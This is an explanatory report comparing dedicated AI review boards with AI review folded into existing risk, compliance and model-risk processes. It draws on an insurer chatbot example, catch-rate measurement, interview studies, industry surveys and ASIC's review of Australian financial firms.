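# Dedicated AI review boards and AI checks built into existing risk processes: which catches failures

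## Two ways to organise AI risk review, and how to tell whether they work

AI risk review means finding out whether an AI system could harm its users, the public or the organisation that runs it, and deciding what to do about it. It can happen before a system goes live, afterwards, or both. Organisations arrange it in two main ways. Some create a dedicated review body (the "bolt-on" design), which is a board, committee or office set up to review AI separately from existing risk processes. Others use integrated review, in which the people who already run safety, security, privacy, compliance or release checks also check AI systems. A hybrid design combines the two, with a central AI body that sets the rules and decides high-risk cases while existing teams handle the rest.

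Insurance regulators have left the choice to insurers. NAIC (2023), the association of US state insurance regulators, expects every insurer to have a written AI programme, but the insurer may run it inside or outside its general risk management and use new or existing committees. The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, gives European insurers much the same freedom. Advisers disagree about which approach is better. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told FutureCIO that standalone AI governance is a mistake and that companies should extend what they already have. *The Case for Treating AI Governance as a Standalone Imperative* (SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich, 2026) calls a central, dedicated function the most sustainable arrangement for companies that use AI at scale. Companies are split too. In the surveys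 collected in *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025), between a third and a little over half of respondents had some dedicated AI body.

### A chatbot at an insurer

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their home policies. Its claims department buys a language model from a vendor and connects it to the policy documents. Such a project would be ordinary. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers in EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) already used generative AI, though most were still at the trial stage. Customer-facing tools such as chatbots made up 36% of the uses, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*.

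The EU's AI Act classes AI used for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance as high-risk. A chatbot that answers questions about home policies would normally fall outside that class, though the insurer must still tell customers they are dealing with an AI system. EIOPA expects insurers to assess customer-facing systems more thoroughly than internal ones, give harmed customers a way to complain, and take responsibility for a vendor's system as they would for their own.

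In this example, the insurer sells two home policies with nearly identical wording, and only the more expensive one covers floods. When holders of the cheaper policy ask about water damage, the chatbot sometimes draws on the wrong document and tells them they have flood cover. The table gives one plausible version of each design.

| | Dedicated review body | Integrated review | Hybrid design |
|---|---|---|---|
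| Who registers the chatbot | The project manager, on the AI board's intake form | The project manager, in the ordinary software and personal-data registers | The project manager, in a single AI register with a risk questionnaire |
| Who reviews it | The AI board | Privacy, security and compliance teams, each for its own part | The central AI office, using those teams' checks |
| Who approves it | The AI board | The release manager, once each team has signed | The central AI office, because customers will rely on the answers |
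| Who watches it after launch | The claims department; the board looks again once a year | The call-quality and complaints teams | Operations staff, against limits that the AI office has set |
| Who can switch it off | The head of claims, on the board's advice | IT operations | The operations manager on duty, or the AI office |

An AI board has one good chance to catch the fault before launch. Somebody on the board knows that language models mix up similar documents and can ask for a test on pairs of near-identical policies. The intake form also feeds an inventory, the register reviewers use to see which AI systems exist, so the marketing department cannot easily launch a second chatbot that nobody has reviewed. The board is less likely to notice problems after launch because it does a point-in-time review, an assessment made once or at set intervals. If the vendor swaps in a new version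 of the model in March, the board may not hear of it until the following January. The board also lacks full stop authority, the power to block a launch or switch off a running system. It can block a launch, but it has to persuade the head of claims to switch off a system that is already running.

Integrated review offers more chances to catch the fault, but each is less certain to succeed. The compliance team already checks call-centre scripts against the policy wording, and an officer who knows the flood exclusion well may see the error in the first transcript she reads. The call-quality team samples conversations every week. IT operations can withdraw the chatbot like any other bad release, without calling a meeting. But it is quite possible that the privacy team asks what personal data the chatbot stores, the security team asks whether a customer could trick it into revealing a neighbour's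 policy, and each assumes that someone else is responsible for the accuracy of the answers. That would be an ownership gap, meaning a known or knowable risk that no named person has both the duty and the power to fix.

In the hybrid design, the project manager's answers to the questionnaire largely determine who reviews the system. If he writes that the chatbot will tell customers what their policies cover, it goes to the specialists, but if he calls it a "search tool for frequently asked questions", the claims department's own risk manager approves it and the specialists never see it. After launch, the operations staff carry out continuous monitoring, which means ongoing measurement with thresholds that trigger action. For example, they might compare a daily sample of answers with the policy text and take the chatbot offline when more than one answer in two hundred is wrong. Several large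 companies divide the work in a similar way. *AI governance as an enterprise business initiative*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Uber, Microsoft, Google, Mastercard and Pfizer have all referred to central AI-governance offices that lead on policy and training, while the teams that deploy AI carry out the governance itself. Spink and Davis report that at the drug company AstraZeneca, an AI Resolution Board reviews and approves the high-risk uses and a separate consultancy service advises project teams.

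### Three lines of defence

Most large companies already divide responsibility for risk using a scheme called the three lines of defence, and an AI review process has to fit into it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which did most to spread the scheme, dropped the word "defence" in 2020 and reissued the model in July 2026 with little substantive change, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the current version. The first line is managers and operational staff, who own the risk and run the controls day to day. The second is specialists in fields such as risk and compliance, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of both, reports to the board of directors and takes no management decisions.

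At the insurer, the claims department and its engineers are the first line for the chatbot. The second line already includes compliance, the data protection officer and the actuarial function. AAE (2025), the European actuaries' association, welcomed EIOPA's clarification of their roles and those of internal audit and the company's board, with an AI officer or committee as a possible addition. A dedicated review body usually puts the AI expertise in that additional unit. Integrated review spreads it among the existing second-line teams and sometimes moves it into the first line as well. *The Three Lines Intertwined*, in Internal Auditor, argues that specialists who work inside daily operations build ownership of risk and make controls more responsive. The hybrid keeps a core of central experts and trains some people in the departments.

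An AI board that approves launches fits awkwardly in the second line, because a second-line body advises and challenges while the manager who owns the risk makes the decision. The board has taken over part of that decision, and the head of claims can later say, with some justification, that the board signed off the launch. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) makes a similar distinction for legal teams, placing a team that only gives opinions in the second line and one that is actually responsible for compliance in the first.

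Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, favours the integrated approach. He advises big technology companies to widen the duties of their existing risk teams, because a new AI-specific team could diffuse responsibility, and to place AI auditors inside internal audit. The main difficulty, which he concedes, is that existing teams mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation and pay little attention to harm to society. His list of how risks go uncovered is useful for examining any case: nobody may have the job, two teams may each believe the other has it, or the person responsible may lack the expertise, information or time.

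Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three-lines scheme reduces risk and found none, only some evidence that internal audit helps. He also collects serious complaints that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line, are too close to the people who earn the profits, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. An AI board that works from a project manager's intake form is in the same position, as is a privacy team that works from a questionnaire.

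### Form and authority

People comparing the two designs tend to conflate two choices that Spink and Davis separate. The first is the form of the body, meaning whether the organisation creates a new one for AI or gives the job to an existing one. The second is the location of authority, meaning whether one central body decides or the business units decide for themselves.

The familiar pairings are a new body with central authority (the AI board) and existing bodies with dispersed authority (privacy, security and compliance teams). The other two pairings are also possible. The insurer could give its twenty-year-old group risk committee authority over every AI decision, which would pair an existing body with central authority. Or it could set up a small AI panel in each of its motor, home and life divisions, which would pair new bodies with dispersed authority. The Australian Tax Office, one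 of Spink and Davis's examples, first relied on its existing risk and strategy committees to oversee AI and later added a dedicated data and analytics committee. That changed the form of oversight but did not necessarily make authority more central.

If companies with central AI boards do better than companies with scattered existing checks, the comparison cannot show whether the creation of a new body or the central authority helped. Some standard complaints also confuse these two differences. Spink and Davis list the bottleneck, with every project waiting for one committee, among the drawbacks of dedicated bodies, but central authority causes the queue, so an existing group risk committee would have one too. Likewise, dispersed authority risks inconsistent standards whether the bodies are old or new.

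### Measuring detection

The natural measure of a review process is its catch rate, the share of failures that the organisation's own process blocks or finds before they cause harm or outsiders report them:

C = B / (B + P)

Here B is the number of failures that the organisation blocked or found internally in time, and P is the number it missed. An insurer that caught six failures and missed four has a catch rate of 6/10, or 60%.

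A board that blocks every proposal lets no failure past and scores 100% on this measure, so an evaluation also needs to count false alarms, meaning systems that the process blocked or delayed although they would have worked. Two further measures, the stage of detection and the time to detection, show how useful a catch was. The stage might be design, pre-launch testing, a limited trial, monitoring in use, a customer's complaint or a regulator's letter. Time matters because harm accumulates. If the chatbot holds 2,000 conversations a day and gives the wrong flood answer in 1% of them, it misinforms 20 customers a day. A weekly sample that finds the fault on day seven limits the damage to 140 wrong answers, compared with 7,300 if an annual review finds it after a year.

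The problem is B, because when a board blocks the chatbot, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as past decisions hiding the true outcome in some cases. The standard example, discussed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. A judge who detains a defendant until trial cannot find out whether that person would have turned up in court if released.

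The notation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can be applied to AI review. Y* is 1 if a system would fail in use and 0 if it would not, and Z is 1 if the organisation launches it and 0 if a reviewer blocks it. The records then contain only Y = Z × Y*. Y is 0 for every blocked system, so the records can't show whether the reviewer prevented a failure or blocked a system that would not have failed.

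In an invented example, a company considers 200 systems in a year, launches 180 and blocks 20. Twelve of the 180 fail. The company's monitoring catches three in time, and customers or regulators find the other nine. The catch rate is 3/12, or 25%, if none of the blocked systems would have failed (B = 3), and 23/32, or about 72%, if all of them would have (B = 23). The company's records are equally consistent with both rates, and for the same reason the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

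Statistical corrections exist, but they rely on assumptions that fit review poorly. The 2026 paper's firmest results depend on two assumptions: that among cases that look alike on the record, the decision is unrelated to the hidden outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of being decided either way. A good reviewer breaks the first assumption because she is employed to notice what the form leaves out. A board that always refuses some category of system, such as face recognition, breaks the second. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. That may help to train a prediction model, but using it to evaluate the experts would assume in advance that they are right when they agree.

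Testing partly solves this problem. If a reviewer runs the chatbot before launch and it promises flood cover to somebody without any, the failure has been observed and counts in B, whereas a concern in the minutes that the chatbot "may produce inaccurate outputs" does not. P leaves out the failures that nobody noticed. For example, a customer who wrongly believes she has flood cover won't complain if her house never floods. An organisation that is bad at picking up failures after launch will therefore record a low P and an inflated catch rate. Published cases have the opposite bias, because the failures that reach newspapers and courts are mostly ones that review missed, and companies seldom announce the ones they stopped.

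Organisations usually count activity. Schuett lists risks identified, incidents and the percentage of staff with training as typical indicators for a second line. None of these is a detection rate, and a rise in recorded incidents can mean that the systems got worse or that somebody began looking for incidents. Counts of reviews and approvals are even weaker evidence. Four hundred reviews and four hundred approvals would be equally consistent with excellent engineering and with box-ticking, where a required step is completed in a way that could not change the decision. Delay doesn't show that review works either. IAPP's *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room* distinguishes slowing deployment from managing risk.

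### What each design should catch, if its advocates are right

The case for a dedicated board rests on expertise, independence and a single entry point. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich argue that privacy teams look at data flows and security teams at applications, whereas AI needs someone to review the purpose, model, data and setting together. They say the older teams do not normally check for biased or invented answers. Spink and Davis add that a single intake process stops systems from escaping oversight, and that reviewers outside the delivery team are less prone to its optimism, which is also why banks have independent specialists review their quantitative models. If they are right, AI boards should catch faults in systems that privacy, security and compliance teams had already approved, and their inventories should include systems missing from every other register. SchianodiCola and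 Sethaphanich give no count of failures caught to support their argument, and SchianodiCola works for Credo AI, a vendor in the field.

Supporters of integrated review argue that the people who run release checks see a system while it is still easy to change and continue to see it after launch, know what a correct answer looks like, and can already halt a release. If they are right, integrated review should catch faults earlier, catch more of them in operation, and stop them soon after they are found. Evidence that AI faults are repeatedly missed between teams would count against this view, and there is some reason to fear that they are. Company-wide risks are harder to detect when information stays in separate functions, according to IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), which cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. In 60% of their organisations,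 work to combine the findings of those functions had not started or was at an early stage, and only 9% had a mature arrangement.

The two camps also disagree about which arrangement should come first. SchianodiCola and Sethaphanich expect companies to start by extending the work of their existing teams and end with a dedicated function. Spink and Davis recommend that most organisations investing heavily in AI start with a dedicated body, and expect its work to move into ordinary risk management as staff learn. If the first view is right, AI boards in experienced organisations should catch more failures over time, whereas if the second is right, they should find fewer that the ordinary teams had missed.

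Both sets of arguments apply to a hybrid, which also adds a weak point, the sorting of cases. Its central experts should do well on the cases they see, and its failures should cluster among the systems that someone rated low-risk.

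## What organisations report about their AI review boards

Companies publish little about how their AI review boards work, so most of the evidence comes from asking the people involved. The fullest account is *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). The three researchers, from the nonprofit research institute RTI International, contacted 35 people who work with AI or data science. They interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023, for half an hour to an hour each. They chose technical staff over executives because executives may know a company's policy without having had to follow it.

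Eight of the 17 had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. The table describes all eight.

| Sector | Members | What it reviews | How it meets | Power over launch | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Cases chosen by risk | Quarterly | None | None given |
| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | Documentation | As releases require | None | Undecided |
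| Health | One-third from leadership | Everything | As releases require | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before deployment |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote | Undecided |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Monthly, in writing, and as releases require | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
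| Health | Clinicians | What developers ask it to review | In writing | None | None given |
| Finance | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in proportion to risk | In writing | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in proportion to risk | In writing | Consensus | Absence of public failures |

Five of the boards could decide whether a system went ahead and three could only advise. Six of the 17 interviewees said enforcing responsibility was a problem, and it was worst where the board had no power to decide. Five boards relied on volunteers. Two had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to finish reviews on time because its members put their main jobs first. Approval times varied widely. At one finance company, a low-risk approval could be almost instant and a complex one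 took two weeks to a month. A health interviewee described a process of more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks, for tools used alongside electronic health records.

The last column is the weakest, because only one board counted the issues it caught before deployment and only one looked at failures that became public. No board recorded both numbers, so none could calculate a catch rate. Registered tools and completed reviews measure activity. Overdue findings are a useful measure of whether anyone fixes what the reviewers found, but not of what they missed. None of the interviewees could name a threshold that would count as success. Two of them, from health and finance, wanted to start counting the mistakes that review caught. One pointed out that without such a count, responsible-AI staff are often among the first to lose their jobs, because they score badly on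 measures of code and efficiency.

### Why boards and integration both came out well

The study by Hadley and colleagues can be cited in support of either design. They conclude that review boards are among the more effective measures an organisation can take. But when they asked what makes AI governance succeed, the most common answer was integration with existing governance bodies or methods (10 of the 17), followed by support from leadership (six).

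The two findings concern different questions. The authors compared boards with written policies, a single responsible executive, outside audits and staff training. Interviewees doubted that policies changed much without something to enforce them. They worried that a single executive would have too much work, too narrow a range of knowledge and possible conflicts of interest. Only the two finance companies used outside audits, and only one organisation was developing training. A board looks good against these alternatives, but nobody compared it with privacy, security and compliance teams doing the same work without one. Integration came up separately, as a condition for success. It is consistent to think that a board is better than a policy document and that it achieves little unless it is connected to the processes that release software and manage risk.

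Some of the boards were already part of existing risk processes. Those in finance consisted of model risk officers, who work in model risk management, the practice by which banks register, test, independently review and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. Hadley and colleagues count these as review boards, though they could equally be classed as integrated review. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) describes a similar mixture at the payments company Mastercard. Its AI team screens projects through a process within the company's wider risk framework, consults specialists such as intellectual-property lawyers when needed, and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders.

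Not every existing committee is suited to reviewing AI. Some writers have proposed using institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, but no interviewee thought these were enough. These boards oversee research, data projects are often exempt from their review, and the boards are not set up to monitor a system for years after launch.

The opinions of 17 interviewees are limited evidence. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. This sample was far from random, because Hadley and colleagues recruited people through direct contact, social media, referrals and two conferences, one of them on fairness in algorithms. All four interviewees in health and both in finance had a board, compared with two of the other eleven, so any advantage of boards is hard to separate from the habits of heavily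 regulated industries. More fundamentally, people can only report the failures they heard about, and Hadley and colleagues concede that technical staff in a large organisation may not see what happens before or after their own part of the work.

### How common the boards are

Spink and Davis collect three larger surveys that give a rough idea of how many organisations have such a body. In a 2024 Gartner poll, 55% of 1,808 respondents said their organisation had an AI board. IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 and found that 39% of organisations had an AI governance committee, rising to 49% among those working on AI governance. In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, 33% of 418 Australian respondents had an AI risk or governance committee, compared with 90% of the 50 highest-scoring organisations.

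The newest figure is lower, with 26% of organisations having a dedicated board-level AI committee in IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), although 98% had formally made someone at board level responsible for AI risk. According to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026), the survey covered 3,221 executives in September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

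These numbers count different things, so they don't show a decline from 55% to 26%. IBM's figure excludes committees of managers. IAPP's includes any committee "where AI is discussed among other topics", so an existing risk committee with AI on its agenda counts. EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, reports in a press release that 70% of technology companies manage AI approvals centrally, but an existing committee could hold that authority.

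A committee also doesn't guarantee that anyone is accountable for the risk. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on 514 heads of information security, of whom 15% to 19%, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. The accountable executive was most often the head of security in companies with revenue below $1 billion, the chief information officer in those between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a chief AI officer or head of AI in those above $10 billion, though only 22% of the largest companies had given that person the job. AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) presents a survey of more than 400 risk and compliance professionals, in which unclear ownership was the most common barrier, named by 44%. AuditBoard, which sells software for this work, describes formal committees that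 look coherent on paper but lack clear roles in practice.

### Do organisations with a committee have fewer problems?

IAPP reports that organisations with a committee had fewer issues. Spink and Davis repeat the finding as a benefit of dedicated bodies, writing that these organisations had fewer issues when developing AI systems. The data do not support a claim that strong, because the "issues" are complaints about running AI governance, such as unclear expectations or having no representative in senior management. IAPP did not count faulty systems or harmed customers.

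Judging by its charts, IAPP calculated what share of the people who named each problem had a committee. Of those who complained that AI governance had no senior representation, 39% had a committee, compared with 49% of everyone working on AI governance. About 35% named this problem, so if the same people answered both questions, roughly 28% of those with a committee named it, compared with 42% of those without.

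Few of the other problems showed such a sizeable gap. Of the 16 problems that IAPP charted against committees, five were significantly less common where there was a committee: lack of senior representation, unclear expectations, lack of a clear mandate, and directors' poor understanding of AI and of AI governance. The other eleven showed no significant difference. They include poor integration with related work and the absence of tangible metrics; for each, 50% of those reporting the problem had a committee. So having a committee made no visible difference to integration, which Hadley's interviewees named most often, or to measurement, which they found hard.

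Some of the five differences are almost true by definition, since a committee of senior people is a form of senior representation and a committee with a charter has a mandate. The others could easily be causes of having a committee rather than effects, because directors who already understand AI are more likely to approve one. IAPP surveyed each respondent only once, so it can't distinguish cause from effect. It admits that it does not know whether organisations adopted AI first or set up the committee first.

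Size is another possible explanation. Committees existed at 36% of organisations that expected to need one to ten people for AI governance in the following year, and at 87% of those that expected to need 21 to 30. Organisations that can hire more specialists have other advantages too, and IAPP's comparison does not control for size or budget. This could exaggerate the benefit of committees, but it could also hide a real one, because large companies run more AI systems and have more that can go wrong.

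Since 2015, IAPP has surveyed the professional community it serves, as Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) explain in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. Many of these people run the programmes they describe, and those who sit on an AI committee are probably less likely than others to report that AI governance has no voice. The vendor Credo AI helped write the foreword.

Another result from the same survey could support building AI checks into existing processes. Overall, 52% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act, but the share was 67% where an existing privacy team led AI governance, 74% where an ethics and compliance team did, and 36% where IT did. IAPP concludes that privacy or ethics and compliance teams are probably better placed to lead it. But the companies that used ethics and compliance teams had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565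 across the sample, so company size may partly explain the result here too. Confidence is also a poor guide to performance. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), a summary of a survey of more than 500 US business leaders, 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit immediately, while 27% called their governance programme fully mature.

### Surveys that ask about incidents

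Two surveys from autumn 2026 did cover failures. EY (2026) published one in September, which found that companies' controls lagged behind their use of autonomous AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the main figures, which come from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, and 36% said it had already suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. The figures cannot show whether a policy prevents incidents, because only about four of the companies lacked one. They do show that having a policy does not guarantee that people follow it, since 47% acknowledged that their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports this finding.

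One EY result comes closer to measuring detection than a count of meetings does. Among organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and according to Neely, the reviews then changed deployment decisions. The result doesn't include problems the reviewers missed, or show whether the reviewers belonged to a dedicated AI body or to an ordinary audit or risk team.

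In IBM's survey, 80% of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board of directors or top management in the past year. The incidents included agent failures, data exposures and wrong decisions. Only 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. IBM announced these figures for the whole sample, so they don't show whether the quarter of organisations with a dedicated committee fared better. Even separate figures might mislead, since companies with a board-level AI committee could report more incidents reaching the top simply because they had a group to report them to.

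Other surveys relate governance to business results. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives about their companies but did not count AI failures. It found that companies with real-time monitoring of AI were 34% more likely to see better revenue growth and 65% more likely to see better cost savings. Monitoring may have helped, or prosperous companies may be more able to afford it.

Tom Puthiyamadam, a managing partner at the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, criticises central boards most sharply, arguing that they become overwhelmed and slow work down without reducing risk. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports on the firm's survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders, in which 46% chose governance or compliance barriers when asked for up to three reasons why AI had underperformed or failed, more than chose any other reason. This offers some support for his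 claim that boards become overwhelmed and cause delays. But a "barrier" could be a slow committee or the lack of anyone able to approve a project, and the question did not measure risk.

### Starting with a dedicated body and folding it in later

Spink and Davis, of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, recommend that organisations start with a dedicated AI review body and rely on ordinary risk management later, so they would not have to choose permanently between the two. The institute published their advice in October 2025. They say the body should normally have central authority and answer to a single senior executive. Few people in an organisation understand AI at the start, they argue, and bringing them together with lawyers, risk staff and business managers spreads the knowledge faster than leaving each team to work it out alone.

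The recommendation has conditions. An organisation can rely on its existing structures if it makes only limited, low-risk use of AI, if those structures work well and can adapt, and if everyone agrees which executive is responsible. A shortage of time or staff can also justify it. Small companies may need only one accountable executive and a small working group. In each case, the existing teams need training and revised procedures for the ways AI differs from ordinary software. Spink and Davis think existing structures are probably not enough on their own if AI could significantly affect customers or employees, if the organisation is in a regulated industry, or if AI is used throughout its core business. The insurer's chatbot would meet at least two of those criteria.

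They also warn that a new body can become merely symbolic unless it has clear accountability, working links with other teams and formal power to make decisions. Hadley's interviewees asked for similar things.

The evidence for the sequence is thin. Spink and Davis cite a 2023 white paper from an industry working group for the idea that a body can be transitional. They also draw on workshops with more than 200 corporate leaders, many of whom were struggling with this choice, and on an Australian regulator's ranking of financial firms by maturity. Their evidence for the benefits of committees comes from IAPP. They give no source for their claim that organisations with mature structures report fewer failed projects. KPMG and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which both sell advice on governance, are advisory partners of the institute's programme.

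EY observes that technology companies commonly move from central to shared control as they develop, which fits the predicted sequence, though it concerns authority more than the form of the body. But in IAPP's data, committees were more common in organisations with larger and growing AI governance programmes, so they don't look temporary. IAPP's data come from a single survey in 2024, however, and it could have surveyed those organisations before the handover.

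The advice lacks a test for when to hand over. Spink and Davis list questions for anyone designing an AI body and mark the ones to settle at the outset. The marked questions include whether the body is permanent or temporary, but not when and how to review its effectiveness. An organisation could follow the list, open a temporary board and have no agreed way to tell whether the ordinary teams were ready to take over. The danger is greatest in a bad year, when a board that cannot show what it has caught is easy to cut.

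## Australian financial firms: central AI committees and existing frameworks compared

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, asked 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms to list the AI systems that affected consumers and explain how they governed them. As a regulator, ASIC could ask for documents, whereas surveys rely on what people choose to report about their own organisations. It published the results in *Beware the gap* (Report 798, 2024). The firms reported 624 uses of AI that were running or in development in December 2023. ASIC examined every use in firms that had few and a selection in firms that had many, and met 12 of the firms in June 2024 to ask further questions.

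ASIC defined AI broadly enough to include two systems from 2000. Generative AI made up 5% of the systems in use but 22% of those in development. Most of the others were well-understood statistical models that predicted, for example, whether a borrower would default or a customer would buy a product, and they generally assisted staff instead of deciding alone. The evidence is therefore mainly about scoring and prediction, with little on chatbots like the one in the insurance example. Three firms reported more than 100 uses each, while 11 reported fewer than six, including two that reported none.

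### Three types of governance

ASIC placed the firms on a spectrum of maturity and described three types of governance along it.

The least mature firms had latent governance, meaning they had not considered the risks of AI. If they used AI, they relied entirely on their general risk framework, and any weakness in that framework carried over to how they managed AI risks.

Firms in the middle took a leveraged and decentralised approach. They had considered AI and governed it through their existing risk arrangements. Individual business lines proposed AI systems as they needed them. Someone was accountable for each model, or for the AI in each business unit, but not every firm had a senior executive accountable for all of its AI. Some of these firms left AI out of their risk appetite statement, which sets out how much risk a company will accept, because they thought the existing categories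 already covered it. According to ASIC, how well this approach worked depended on how robust the existing arrangements were, how much AI the firm used and for what, and whether it had considered its strategy.

The most mature firms governed AI strategically and centrally. They generally had a written AI strategy, a risk appetite statement that mentioned AI, an AI committee or council, regular reports to the board of directors, and policies for every stage of a system's life.

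The second type is close to integrated review, and the third usually includes a dedicated review body, though many firms of that type probably had a hybrid design. Latent governance is neither, because these firms had not added any AI checks to their existing processes. Their place at the bottom of ASIC's ranking is therefore not evidence against integrated review, which they had not tried. In practice, the first two types were hard to tell apart. About half of the 23 firms had changed their risk policies to deal with AI. Most of the others relied on their existing policies, and in some cases ASIC could not tell whether anyone had decided that these were enough.

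### AI use compared with maturity

ASIC then compared the maturity of each firm's governance with the amount of consumer-facing or consumer-affecting AI it used, which produced four groups.

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI use | 9 firms | 4 firms |
| Significant AI use | 2 firms | 8 firms |

ASIC was most worried about the two firms with significant AI use and immature governance. Both were relatively small and neither used generative AI. But they had deployed AI systems that affected consumers without considering the particular problems of AI or changing their existing frameworks, which were weak. The eight firms with significant use and more mature governance had 18 of the 22 generative AI systems in use. ASIC thought their arrangements broadly matched their use of AI but could come under strain as that use grew. The four firms with mature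 governance and little AI seemed to be deliberately limiting their use, and the other nine had few systems and no specific arrangements for AI.

ASIC had expected a clear correlation between governance maturity and AI use, but described the result as more nuanced. Eight of the ten heavier users still had more mature governance, compared with four of the 13 lighter users. Firms may build governance because they use a lot of AI, or having governance may make them feel able to use more. ASIC's data fit either explanation because they came from a single point in time.

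Only seven firms, about 30%, had an AI committee or council or were setting one up, which is close to the share of Australian organisations in the Responsible AI Index. Twelve firms had relatively mature governance, so at least five of them had reached that level without having a committee or setting one up. The better committees brought together executives from several functions and had clear authority over how the firm used AI. Others met infrequently and had a vague mandate, so counting them as dedicated review bodies probably overstates how much they reviewed.

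Fourteen firms planned to use more AI. Thirteen of them were improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have finished the improvements before expanding its use of AI.

### Four cases of detection

ASIC did not name the firms in its case studies, but some of the cases show who noticed a problem and what happened next.

The most serious case was a lender that had ten uses of AI but no AI strategy, no policy on designing or overseeing AI, and no risk rating for any of the ten. One of its models scored applicants on how likely they were to default. The score was only one input to the lending decision, but it could lead the firm to refuse someone credit or offer less. About ten months after the model went live, a senior committee received an internal report that the firm had developed it with "limited understanding" of the outside vendor's platform, that critical documentation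 was missing and that monitoring was poor. The report described the model as a black box whose effect on an applicant's score nobody could explain. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one.

The lender found this problem itself, but it is hard to say whether that counts as a catch, because the model had already influenced ten months of lending decisions. A lender that can't explain a score will also struggle to work out whether the score led it to wrongly refuse anyone a loan. The delay after the report matters even more, because the model stayed in use although a senior committee knew about the problem. ASIC does not say whether the committee had the authority to stop the model or who owned it, so the delay may have come from unclear ownership or from a decision to accept the risk until a replacement was ready. Either way, an AI committee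 would have helped only if it could have acted faster than the senior committee did.

In the second case, a firm's model risk policy required staff to enter every model in a central register, and the firm had built a system to maintain the register and manage each model from development onwards. The firm discovered that models were missing from the register and that some staff had not followed the system, but only because ASIC had asked it for a list of AI uses.

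So even a central register can miss systems, and dispersed registers have problems too. Several firms needed extra time to assemble their lists, and ASIC suspected that some had no AI inventory or had recorded their models in several registers. Even a complete inventory is of limited use if new rules apply only to new systems. One insurer had introduced a requirement to consider telling customers about AI, but had not applied it to a claims model it had been using for several years.

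In the third case, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores of a credit-default model built on the vendor's platform. The lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change. A review before launch could not have caught a fault introduced by this recalibration. The lender needed a rule requiring a new test whenever a vendor changed a model, and someone with the power to delay the change until the test was done.

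Another firm in ASIC's review had such a rule. It expected suppliers to prove that someone independent had validated their models, and it also validated the models itself before using them. It set up a process for learning about model changes and getting performance monitoring results. The firm did this through its existing supplier-risk and model-risk requirements, which makes it a good example of integrated review. Many firms depended on outside models. Third parties had developed the models in 30% of all the uses, and 13 of the 23 firms relied on them for at least half of their models. One firm could not identify the AI technique behind some of its models, and complained that vendors rarely offered more than marketing material.

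The fourth case is the clearest success. Staff at a lender noticed during routine weekly monitoring that its credit-default model was producing unexpected scores. They traced the cause and found that the fault had not affected any customers. ASIC does not say whether the lender had an AI committee, so the case supports weekly monitoring but not any particular type of governance.

However, weekly monitoring might not have exposed problems with the black-box model. Checks for unexpected scores are good at finding changes, and the internal report described the model as stable. A model that has treated some applicants unfairly since its first day can still produce steady scores. To catch that kind of fault, somebody has to test the model before launch or compare outcomes between groups of customers. Very few of the 23 firms raised the risk of such bias in a particular system until ASIC asked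 about it.

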